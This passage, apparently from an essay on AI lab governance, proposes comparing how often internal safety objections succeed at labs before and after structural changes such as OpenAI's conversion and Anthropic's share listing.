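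With such logs, researchers could compare a lab with itself before and after its structure changed, avoiding many of the differences between companies. OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025. The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, and the company listed its shares that November. If objections at Anthropic succeeded less often in the year after the listing, while the rate at Google DeepMind stayed the same, that would be fairly good evidence that public shareholders had contributed to the drop. The labs would have to reconstruct logs for the earlier months from emails and meeting notes, which gets harder as the people who wrote them leave.
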